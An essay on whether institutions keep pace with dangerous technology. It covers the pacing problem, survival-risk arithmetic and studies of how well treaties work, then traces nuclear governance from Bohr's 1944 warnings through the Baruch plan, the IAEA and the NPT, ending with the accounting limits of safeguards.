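# Can institutions keep pace with dangerous technology? The nuclear, biological and AI record since 1945

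## The argument in brief and how it can be tested

Since the first atomic bombs fell in 1945, scientists, philosophers and public officials have argued that humanity's power to destroy is growing faster than its ability to govern that power. They first made the argument about nuclear weapons and then about biological ones, and from the early 2000s a number of writers extended it to powerful technology in general, including artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016), the cosmologist Max Tegmark described a race between power and wisdom. Governments have responded to particular dangers with treaties, inspectorates, export controls and safety agencies. Whether those institutions worked, and whether similar ones could work for AI, depends partly on the record of the past eighty years and partly on what one accepts as proof.

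Here, collective wisdom means a society's ability to foresee a danger, agree on limits, enforce them and revise them when they prove wrong. Without a definition like this, "wisdom" is too vague to check against the historical record.

### The premises and the evidence for and against them

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Destructive capability grows.
2. The ability to govern it grows more slowly.
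3. Some errors are beyond repair.
4. Catastrophe therefore becomes likely, unless governance catches up.

Destructive capability depends on how much harm one actor can do and on how many actors can do it, and one can fall while the other rises. A country can dismantle half its warheads in the same decade that a cheaper way of enriching uranium gives ten more governments the ability to build a bomb. In the simple survival model of *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the first use of a lethal technology ends the civilization. If a fixed number of actors gives a median survival of 600 years in this model, growth of 1% a year in that number cuts the median to about 190. The calculation holds each actor's chance of using the technology fixed, so it leaves out any improvement in defence or deterrence.

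That omission matters because defences that improve faster than weapons would undercut the premise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that the same level of technology may include the means both to engineer pathogens and to detect new diseases, develop vaccines and run quarantines. Falling costs, smaller teams and wider knowledge support the claim that destructive capability grows.

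Legal scholars call the slowness of governance the pacing problem, a term Marchant and Allenby used in the subtitle of their book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, later said in the ASU News article *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that speed is only part of the problem. He said regulators traditionally look at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions of privacy and autonomy that fall outside that remit. The writer Larry Downes gave the idea its best-known form: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) cites Downes and responds that the worry rests partly on technological determinism,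 the belief that technology develops by its own logic while society can only react.

Downes's line is also weak because computing power and legislation have no common unit, so nobody can show that one changes faster than the other. Dates are easier to compare. The premise gains support if the delay between warning and rule stays the same or lengthens while technologies develop faster. It loses support if delays shorten from one technology to the next, or if governments bring in binding rules before the first serious harm.

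The claim that some errors are beyond repair is the hardest to test. A passage from nuclearrisk.org, published in Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012), argues that for 99.9% of human history people could wait for direct evidence of a mistake before correcting it. The results were sometimes horrendous, as in the two world wars, but they never threatened the species. In the last 0.1%, physical power has grown so great that waiting for the evidence may be fatal, and the long success of trial and error makes this hard to notice.

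No one could study a case of total failure afterwards, so the available evidence is indirect. Near misses (events that could have led to catastrophe but did not) and smaller losses that proved permanent support the argument, while recoveries from very large disasters count against it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people might not meet that definition, though it would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. Evidence that humanity would recover from such a war is therefore relevant only to the argument about catastrophe in their sense.

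### Four abilities and the governance lag

Someone foresaw a danger if they described it, in time and in enough detail, to people who could act on it. The evidence is a dated document, such as a memorandum, a scientific letter or a committee report. Forecasters look more accurate in hindsight than they were, so a fair count also includes warnings about dangers that never arrived.

Agreement requires those who can cause the harm to accept a common limit, and they may fail to do so even when all of them see the danger. Tegmark blames incentives that lead each party to act in its own interest, leaving all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. In the current example of custom-made DNA, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, existing international instruments would need only a clarification to oblige suppliers to screen their orders, but consensus on new or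 wider duties is likely to be difficult in the present political climate.

Enforcing an agreement requires a way to detect breaches and a penalty for committing them. Breaches are detected through verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or monitoring that parties keep an agreement. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, provides the broadest evidence on the subject, drawing on 224 studies of treaties among more than two countries. Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect overall. Among these, enforcement, for instance through financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that showed promise of better results. Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms made no detectable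 difference.

That result should worry anyone who relies on reporting duties alone. But Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties have not been rigorously studied. Their averages also combine very different agreements, so the averages cannot show whether a particular inspection system works.

Revision means changing a rule or an institution once it proves wrong. It overlaps with self-correction, which is noticing a harmful practice and changing it before the damage becomes irreversible. Both face the Collingridge dilemma. It is easy to change course early in a technology's life, when it is hard to know what will go wrong, but by the time the faults are plain, industries, armies and habits depend on the technology. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) connects this dilemma to the pacing problem.

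These abilities together determine the governance lag, which is the time between a danger becoming known and a rule binding those who can cause it. The lag starts when a specific warning reaches people with authority to act and ends when a binding rule takes effect. Suppose scientists warn ministers in 1960, a treaty binds half of the states that can cause the danger in 1970, and the rest join in 1985. The lag is ten years for the first half and twenty-five for the second, so giving only one figure would be misleading.

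Voluntary codes do not count as ending the lag, but they may still reduce the danger, so it makes sense to record them separately. Marchant argues in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that non-binding rules are the least bad option for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, but concedes that it is hard to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits. The length of a lag also means little unless it is compared with how fast the danger develops, because a thirty-year delay does no harm if the threat takes forty years to mature.

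### The arithmetic of survival

Annual risk is the probability that a given catastrophe happens in one year, if it has not happened before. Write p₁ for the risk in the first year, p₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is then the product of the chances of surviving each one:

S(n) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for n years is 0.99ⁿ. That chance falls below one half after 69 years and keeps falling towards zero. In a second case, the annual risk also starts at 1% but declines smoothly, halving every 50 years.

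| Years survived | Risk stays at 1% a year | Risk starts at 1% and halves every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 69% |
| 100 | 37% | 58% |
| 200 | 13% | 51% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 48% |
| No limit | 0% | 48% |

For the first half-century, the two worlds look so similar that an observer inside one would struggle to tell which it was, but they diverge after that. In the safer world, most of the danger comes early, and a civilization that survives the first few centuries will probably survive the rest.

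The pace of improvement matters as much as its direction. If the risk halves every 25 years, long-run survival rises to about 69%; if it halves every 100 years, survival drops to about 23%. Timing within each period matters too. If the risk starts at 1% and halves in a single step at the end of every 50 years, long-run survival is about 37%, compared with 48% if it falls gradually at the same overall rate.

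Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the general condition for a chance of surviving for ever, which is that the risk added up over all future time must be finite. If that total is X, the chance of survival in their continuous version of the formula is e^(−X). A falling risk is therefore not always enough. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third and so on, it would shrink towards zero, but the total would grow without limit and the chance of survival would tend to zero, though extremely slowly.

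Philosophers apply the same arithmetic to centuries. In the constant-risk model of *High risk, low reward*, a 20% risk per century leaves an expected future of four more centuries, against nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%. Anyone who thinks the risk is high now and still hopes for a long future must believe that it will fall. This view is called the time of perils hypothesis. Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. *High risk, low reward* concludes instead that the hypothesis lacks good support.

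Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute the view that slowing technology down is the safe course. If technology stops while the risk is above zero, the risk stays constant for ever and the first column of the table applies. If later technology brings safety, moving faster shortens the dangerous period. They add that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

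Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which faster technological growth makes survival impossible. Risk equals the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor, and policy improves on a fixed timetable, so that after t years the factor is 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and survival is possible. Under the same policy, if technology grows in proportion to (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. So acceleration helps when safety measures speed up too, but it can be ruinous when they stay on a fixed timetable. Their favourable result for acceleration assumes a planner who trades consumption against safety optimally, and they allow that extreme policy failures could reverse it. Judging how often and how badly policy has failed requires the historical record.

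### Why a good outcome does not prove a good institution

Judging an institution means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Luck alone can produce a good record. At a constant annual risk of 1%, the chance of getting through eighty years unharmed is about 45%, so eighty quiet years are weak evidence that anyone managed the danger well.

Treaties pose a further problem, because states choose which ones to join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly keep to their treaties with little enforcement. They explained that states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

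Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares measuring a treaty's effect to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Because the sick take it and the healthy do not, comparing the two groups confuses the effect of the drug with that of the disease. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, under which signatories promise not to restrict payments abroad for current transactions such as imports, using data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories had restrictions in about 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76%, but among the countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% before they did so. The IMF generally urged a country to sign only once it had cut its restrictions. After correcting statistically for unobserved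 motives, von Stein concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain countries.

Beth Simmons, whose earlier estimate von Stein had challenged, replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that lifts its restrictions so that it can sign is already responding to the treaty. If conditions later change and it wants to break its commitment, it has a reputation to lose. They also objected to von Stein's statistics. Simmons had found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and by their reading von Stein's method cut this to 13. They showed that most of the gap came from modelling choices unrelated to self-selection. When they matched signatories with similar non-signatories, they got results close to the original estimate.

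Simmons and Hopkins are right that proof that states select themselves into a treaty does not prove the treaty does nothing. But competent researchers' estimates of the size of the effect differed by a factor of two, even with some 3,100 observations of behaviour that governments carry out in the open.

Weapons offer far fewer cases, and governments hide them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from a Washington think tank, examines this problem for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. Some states join with no interest in the bomb. Others want it but join under pressure from allies or in return for civilian technology, and then find that inspectors obstruct them. In a third group, a new government regrets its predecessor's signature but fears the alarm that withdrawal would cause. The treaty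 changes the behaviour of only the second and third groups, because the first would have stayed unarmed anyway. All three have reason to appear uninterested. Matching similar states helps, but it cannot fully correct for concealed motives.

Case histories can sometimes provide better evidence than statistics. The most persuasive evidence for an institution's influence would be records showing that a government wanted to pursue a forbidden activity, that the rule made the activity harder or more likely to be discovered, and that the government changed course for that reason. If the activity began to decline well before the rule, among states with no wish to continue it, that would be evidence against the institution's influence. Neither kind of record is complete, and secrecy about when weapons programmes started or stopped hampers both historical and statistical research.

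## 1945–1957: the first plans for international control of atomic energy

The earliest warnings about nuclear weapons came from people helping to build them, and one reached the American president a year before the first nuclear test. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the secret American-British project. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for Franklin Roosevelt, and the two men discussed it at length in August. Bohr published long extracts from the memorandum in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

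Bohr thought that a temporary lead in atomic weapons might matter less than the permanent danger that would follow. He believed that ordinary controls could not prevent a secret arms race. States would have to open their industries and military preparations to one another, and no government would do that without a guarantee of its own security in return. He therefore wanted the United States and Britain to raise the matter with their allies while the war still united them. The allies could judge one another's sincerity only by asking what each was prepared to concede. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he warned that if they waited until the weapon was far advanced, the offer would look like "an attempt at coercion". He also proposed a standing committee of experts to follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls.

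Winston Churchill had already heard Bohr out with irritation in May 1944. Roosevelt was friendlier, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and make sure Bohr leaked nothing. The governance lag for nuclear weapons therefore begins in 1944, when the two men best placed to act received a specific warning. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, gave similar advice that September. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most.

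In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, set out the case in more detail in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They rejected each way the United States might stay safe on its own. Secrecy would fail because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was bound to have some. A larger arsenal would not deter a surprise attack and might tempt a frightened rival into one. Without an agreement, they wrote, the race would start in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

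The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, because its sudden use on Japan could destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control. The report also argued that if such control was hopeless, the United States should keep the bomb secret for as long as possible to lengthen its lead.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Franck Report had predicted the timing well, and better than many officials did. It was less reliable on other points. It said that the United States might have to scatter its cities and factories across the countryside, which never happened, and that only mistrust, not unwillingness, could prevent an agreement on international control.

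### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 the United Nations (UN) set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. A committee under Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, appointed five consultants to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious idea, a ban on atomic weapons backed by inspectors.

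Peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps. A reactor built for power can also make plutonium for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what its operators intended. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise a new kind of plant. As long as nations competed in the dangerous stages of the work, suspicion alone would give each a reason to cheat.

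The consultants' alternative depended on a fact of physics. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich ores occur only under special geological conditions. Anyone who wants a bomb therefore has to go through a few stages that are hard to hide. The plan worked as follows:

1. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and do all the mining and refining.
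2. The Authority would build and run every plant that enriched uranium or produced plutonium in quantity. It alone would do research on atomic explosives.
3. Nations and companies could do the safer work under licence. This included medical and scientific uses of radioactive materials, small research reactors, and power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel with something added to make it hard to use in a bomb.
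4. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no lead over the others.
5. As knowledge changed, the Authority would redraw the line between dangerous and safe activities.

International ownership would make detection much simpler. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal, and inspectors would no longer have to prove what its owner planned to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a danger signal, and they wanted the signal to come early enough for other states to respond.

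The scheme had technical and political weaknesses. The consultants admitted that a determined state could remove the denaturing material, and they estimated that fuel diverted from a power reactor might yield a few bombs in two or three years. Scientists later established that plutonium of almost any composition can be used in a weapon, so the Authority would have had to own far more of the industry than the consultants supposed. The consultants also left other nations, "alone or in concert", to decide how to respond to a warning.

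The transition was the hardest part of the plan for other countries to accept. Control would start with raw materials, then move to production plants and finally to explosives. Foreign geologists would therefore be surveying Soviet territory while the United States still had its bombs, and the plan set no date for it to stop making them. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that their country would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway, which was useful in Washington but gave Moscow a reason to object.

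### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to present the American proposal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. Baruch addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority and most of its powers but filled two gaps the consultants had left.

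Baruch wanted fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and he insisted that no state should be able to veto them. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block punishment. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

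Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the reverse order.

| | Baruch's proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up controls and penalties | Ban the bomb by treaty |
| American bombs | Given up once the controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | Under an international authority | In national hands |
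| Punishment | No veto | Through the Security Council, with the veto |

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The Soviet terms required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its veto while the United States still had its bombs. In July, soon after the talks began, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on warships.

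Gromyko rejected the American plan outright on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. Soviet diplomats adjusted their position that autumn. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a cable of 7 November in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin how the Americans had reacted and proposed adding international control, to be set up through the Security Council.

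The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, although delegates debated it into 1948.

### Could a better offer have worked?

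Mistrust is the most common explanation for the plan's failure, and both governments had grounds for it. American conventional forces were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so Washington saw the bomb as its counterweight. Moscow saw that the United States had kept the bomb secret from an ally, used it, and now proposed to keep it until everyone else had submitted to inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

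Mistrust and bad terms do not fully explain why the negotiations failed. Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, six days before the vote in New York. Documents in the Digital Archive collection show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible, or even desirable. This is strong evidence against the view of Franck and colleagues that everyone wanted a settlement and only trust was missing.

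Baruch's refusal to allow a veto did real damage for little gain. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would have meant war or something close to it, whatever the voting rules, and Acheson said as much at the time. Baruch's additions gave the Soviet Union an easy excuse to refuse, but dropping them would not have removed its main objection, which was to foreigners owning its mines and plants. That proposal came from the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

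Historians mostly doubt that better terms would have prevented a Soviet bomb. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had followed Bohr's advice. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. Zaidi and Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), give more weight to choices leaders could have made differently. In Hatz's summary, they blame excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring as well as the Cold War and concerns about sovereignty, and they describe the years after 1944 as a rare period in which radical proposals were taken seriously.

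A better offer might still have been worth making. When Baruch spoke, the American monopoly had only three years left, so the United States would have been giving up less than it thought. An early approach of the kind Bohr wanted might have led to some exchange of information, or at least a clearer view of Soviet intentions. It would have told Stalin little that his spies inside the project were not already reporting, but he would have heard about the bomb from his allies. Nothing in the Soviet record suggests he would have stopped work on his own bomb in return.

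### The hydrogen bomb and the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Bohr tried again in his open letter of June 1950, four months after Truman had announced work on a hydrogen bomb. He now urged the countries that had led atomic research to propose full mutual openness themselves, instead of waiting for a control treaty to bring it about. The Korean War broke out sixteen days later, and no government took up the idea.

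Meanwhile, the weapons changed faster than the planners of 1946 had expected. Barnard and colleagues had written that nobody would be able to maintain fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. They meant a sustained reaction, not an explosion, but few of their readers can have expected the United States to set off a fusion device in 1952. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash.

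The philosopher Bertrand Russell responded with a statement that Albert Einstein signed a few days before his death and that Russell made public in London on 9 July 1955. Nine other scientists from both sides of the Cold War also signed it. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto became the classic expression of the idea that human thinking had not caught up with weapons. "We have to learn to think in a new way," it said, warning that the public and many people in authority still imagined a nuclear war as the loss of some cities, whereas a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

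The signatories' argument about treaties was more pessimistic than anything in the plans of 1946. They expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as a war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because the side that did so would win. Banning the weapons would therefore not be enough, and governments would have to give up war itself. The signatories still favoured a ban, provided both sides carried it out sincerely, because it would reduce tension and the fear of a sudden attack.

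The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 explained the danger of nuclear war better than it explained how to prevent it. It offered no inspectorate, no timetable and no way of getting from armed rivalry to the abolition of war, beyond urging governments to acknowledge that war could no longer serve their purposes. It also acknowledged that nobody knew how far lethal fallout would spread. Its most concrete result was the Pugwash conferences, which began in Canada in 1957 and gave scientists from East and West a private place to discuss arms control.

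By the mid-1950s the 1946 plan had also become impractical, because it relied on tracking uranium from the mine onwards and the United States and the Soviet Union had since produced large amounts of bomb material that no outsider had counted. In May 1955 the Soviet government acknowledged that a state could evade international control even after signing an agreement.

### Atoms for Peace and the new agency

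President Dwight Eisenhower had already chosen a more modest approach. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he proposed that governments give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electric power. As contributions grew, they would reduce the stocks available for weapons. Eisenhower said one advantage of the plan was that it could begin without a worldwide inspection system, the issue over which the earlier talks had failed.

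The Soviet government objected in 1954 that the plan left existing arsenals alone and that power reactors would themselves produce material for bombs. The second point was correct, and Barnard and colleagues had made it eight years earlier. Eisenhower's supporters replied that the knowledge was spreading anyway, and that it was better to supply countries on condition of peaceful use than to let them develop the technology without conditions. The Soviet Union eventually joined the negotiations. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

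The statute requires the agency to speed up and widen the use of atomic energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Critics see a conflict of interest, since every reactor the agency promotes adds to the material it has to monitor. The 1946 plan had also combined promotion and control, with good reason, since an agency that took part in research would attract able staff and understand what it was inspecting. Promotion also gave countries without nuclear industries a reason to join and to accept inspectors.

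Under the 1946 plan, an international Authority would have owned the dangerous stages of atomic energy production. The IAEA, established in 1957, instead promoted atomic energy and inspected facilities, while governments kept their mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had considered such an arrangement hopeless. The agency's bank of nuclear material came to little because supplier states preferred to deal directly with their customers. Its safeguards, the accounts and inspections meant to reveal any diversion to weapons, covered only the projects it assisted and whatever else governments chose to place under them.

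## 1957–1991: inspections and a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons

When the IAEA opened in 1957, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and American intelligence analysts expected many more countries to follow. That year they named ten leading candidates and judged Sweden "likely to produce its first weapons in about 1961", according to *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010). On 21 March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Later in the same news conference, he spoke of 15, 20 or 25 in the 1970s, as quoted in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012). After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) predicted that ten more nations had the potential and the incentives to go nuclear,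 according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1957: ten leading candidates, including Canada, Japan and Sweden | None of these three built a bomb |
| 1963: perhaps ten nuclear powers by 1970 | Six, counting Israel's undeclared weapons |
| 1963: perhaps fifteen or twenty by 1975 | Seven, counting India after its test |
| 1974: ten more with the means and the motive | Three more: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea |

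Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them. The forecasters were right that many governments would be able to build a bomb and that many would consider it. More than 30 states have explored the option, according to *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the future of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But the forecasters wrongly expected most of those states to finish. Kennedy also hoped to prevent the spread he described, so his forecast may have failed to come true either because it was wrong or because governments acted on it.

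### The treaty and its bargain

In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which countries with nuclear weapons would not pass them on and the rest would not acquire them. The superpowers took several years to agree on a text. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* traces their cooperation to China's first nuclear test in 1964. According to *Durable institution under fire?*, they acted out of self-interest, to preserve their military lead, keep influence over their allies and stay out of nuclear wars that weaker states might start.

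The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Its main terms are these:

- The five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries to make them.
- All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.
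- Every member keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology promise to share it.
- Every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.
- A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Together, the third and fifth terms leave a gap of the kind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan had warned about. A country can lawfully build an enrichment plant, learn to run it under inspection and then withdraw from the treaty. When individual countries control such plants, other countries have to rely on being warned in time to respond.

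Other countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament from the five that had them. Negotiators widely understood that other countries were unlikely to renounce the bomb indefinitely while five kept it, as *Is the NPT unraveling?* explains. But the treaty set no deadline for disarmament and no limit on arsenals. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 39,000 in 1968 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s.

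France and China refused to join the treaty until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out, so in its early years the treaty did not cover most of the countries whose programmes caused the greatest concern. Bunk compares the treaty in those years to a white picket fence. Several countries capable of building nuclear weapons did accept it, including Sweden, West Germany and Japan, although West Germany and Japan did not ratify it until the mid-1970s.

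The governance lag, measured from Bohr's warning in 1944, was about 26 years for the treaty's first members and 48 for France and China. It continues for India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined.

### How safeguards work

Before the NPT, the IAEA inspected particular reactors or shipments, usually because a supplier had made inspection a condition of sale. In 1971 its board approved a model agreement for treaty members that covered all their nuclear material. The older type of agreement is still used for countries outside the treaty. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency found everything under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan still in peaceful use that year. That finding is compatible with their having nuclear weapons, because inspectors see only what those governments have agreed to show them. The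 five recognised nuclear states choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection.

In a country that has renounced nuclear weapons, safeguards work as follows:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that will hold any.
2. The agency divides each plant into accounting areas, with fixed points where the operator measures what enters, what leaves and what remains.
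3. The operator keeps accounts, and the government reports them to the agency in Vienna.
4. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
5. Between visits, seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements in sensitive areas.
6. At intervals, typically once a year, the operator measures the entire stock and closes the account. If the agency cannot resolve a discrepancy, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

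Inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram, so the agency has set targets for quantity and time. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should be able to detect the diversion of that amount, and it is shortest for material that needs the least work to become a weapon.

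| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The figure for plutonium is not especially cautious. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and a skilled designer can use less.

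### Why large plants are hard to check

Take a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium. This one starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,940 kg and ends with 536 kg. The accountants' formula is:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Here that gives 500 + 8,000 − 7,940 − 536 = 24 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, enough for three bombs. The gap may be only measurement error, because no one can measure plutonium exactly in spent fuel, in solution or in the residue that sticks to pipes. If the error in the balance has a standard deviation of 1% of the plant's throughput, or 80 kg, a gap of 24 kg is well within the normal range.

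The agency has to choose how large a gap will trigger an alarm. If it accepts false alarms in 5% of years with no loss, and the errors follow a bell curve, it must set the limit at 1.645 standard deviations. A true loss must be twice that limit to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm.

| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium handled in a year | 80 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Standard deviation (1%) | 0.8 kg | 80 kg |
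| Gap that triggers an alarm | 1.3 kg | 132 kg |
| Loss the agency would detect 95% of the time | 2.6 kg | 263 kg |
| Chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg | Over 99% | About 6% |

At the small plant, the accounts alone would almost certainly reveal the theft of one bomb's worth. At the large one, the chance of detecting the same theft would be barely higher than the chance of a false alarm when nothing was missing. Reducing the error to 0.3% would help, but a thief could still take nearly 80 kg before detection became 95% likely.

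More frequent accounting has its own drawbacks. If the operator balanced its accounts every month and the error stayed at 1% of the month's throughput, the chance of noticing 8 kg taken within a single month would rise to about a third. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant with nothing missing would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. And someone who removed the 8 kg evenly over the year would take only two-thirds of a kilogram a month.

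At such plants the agency therefore relies heavily on seals, cameras and inspectors stationed there full-time. The 1946 consultants foresaw much of this difficulty but exaggerated how widely it would apply. Most countries with nuclear power have never built a large reprocessing plant, and inspectors can count intact fuel rods one by one.

A second weakness, which affected every country, was that until 1991 the agency mostly checked whether declarations were correct and rarely looked for plants that governments had left out. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme that year exposed the problem. Even so, CSIS notes in the treaty's favour that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea withdrew before its first test.

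### What the statistics can show

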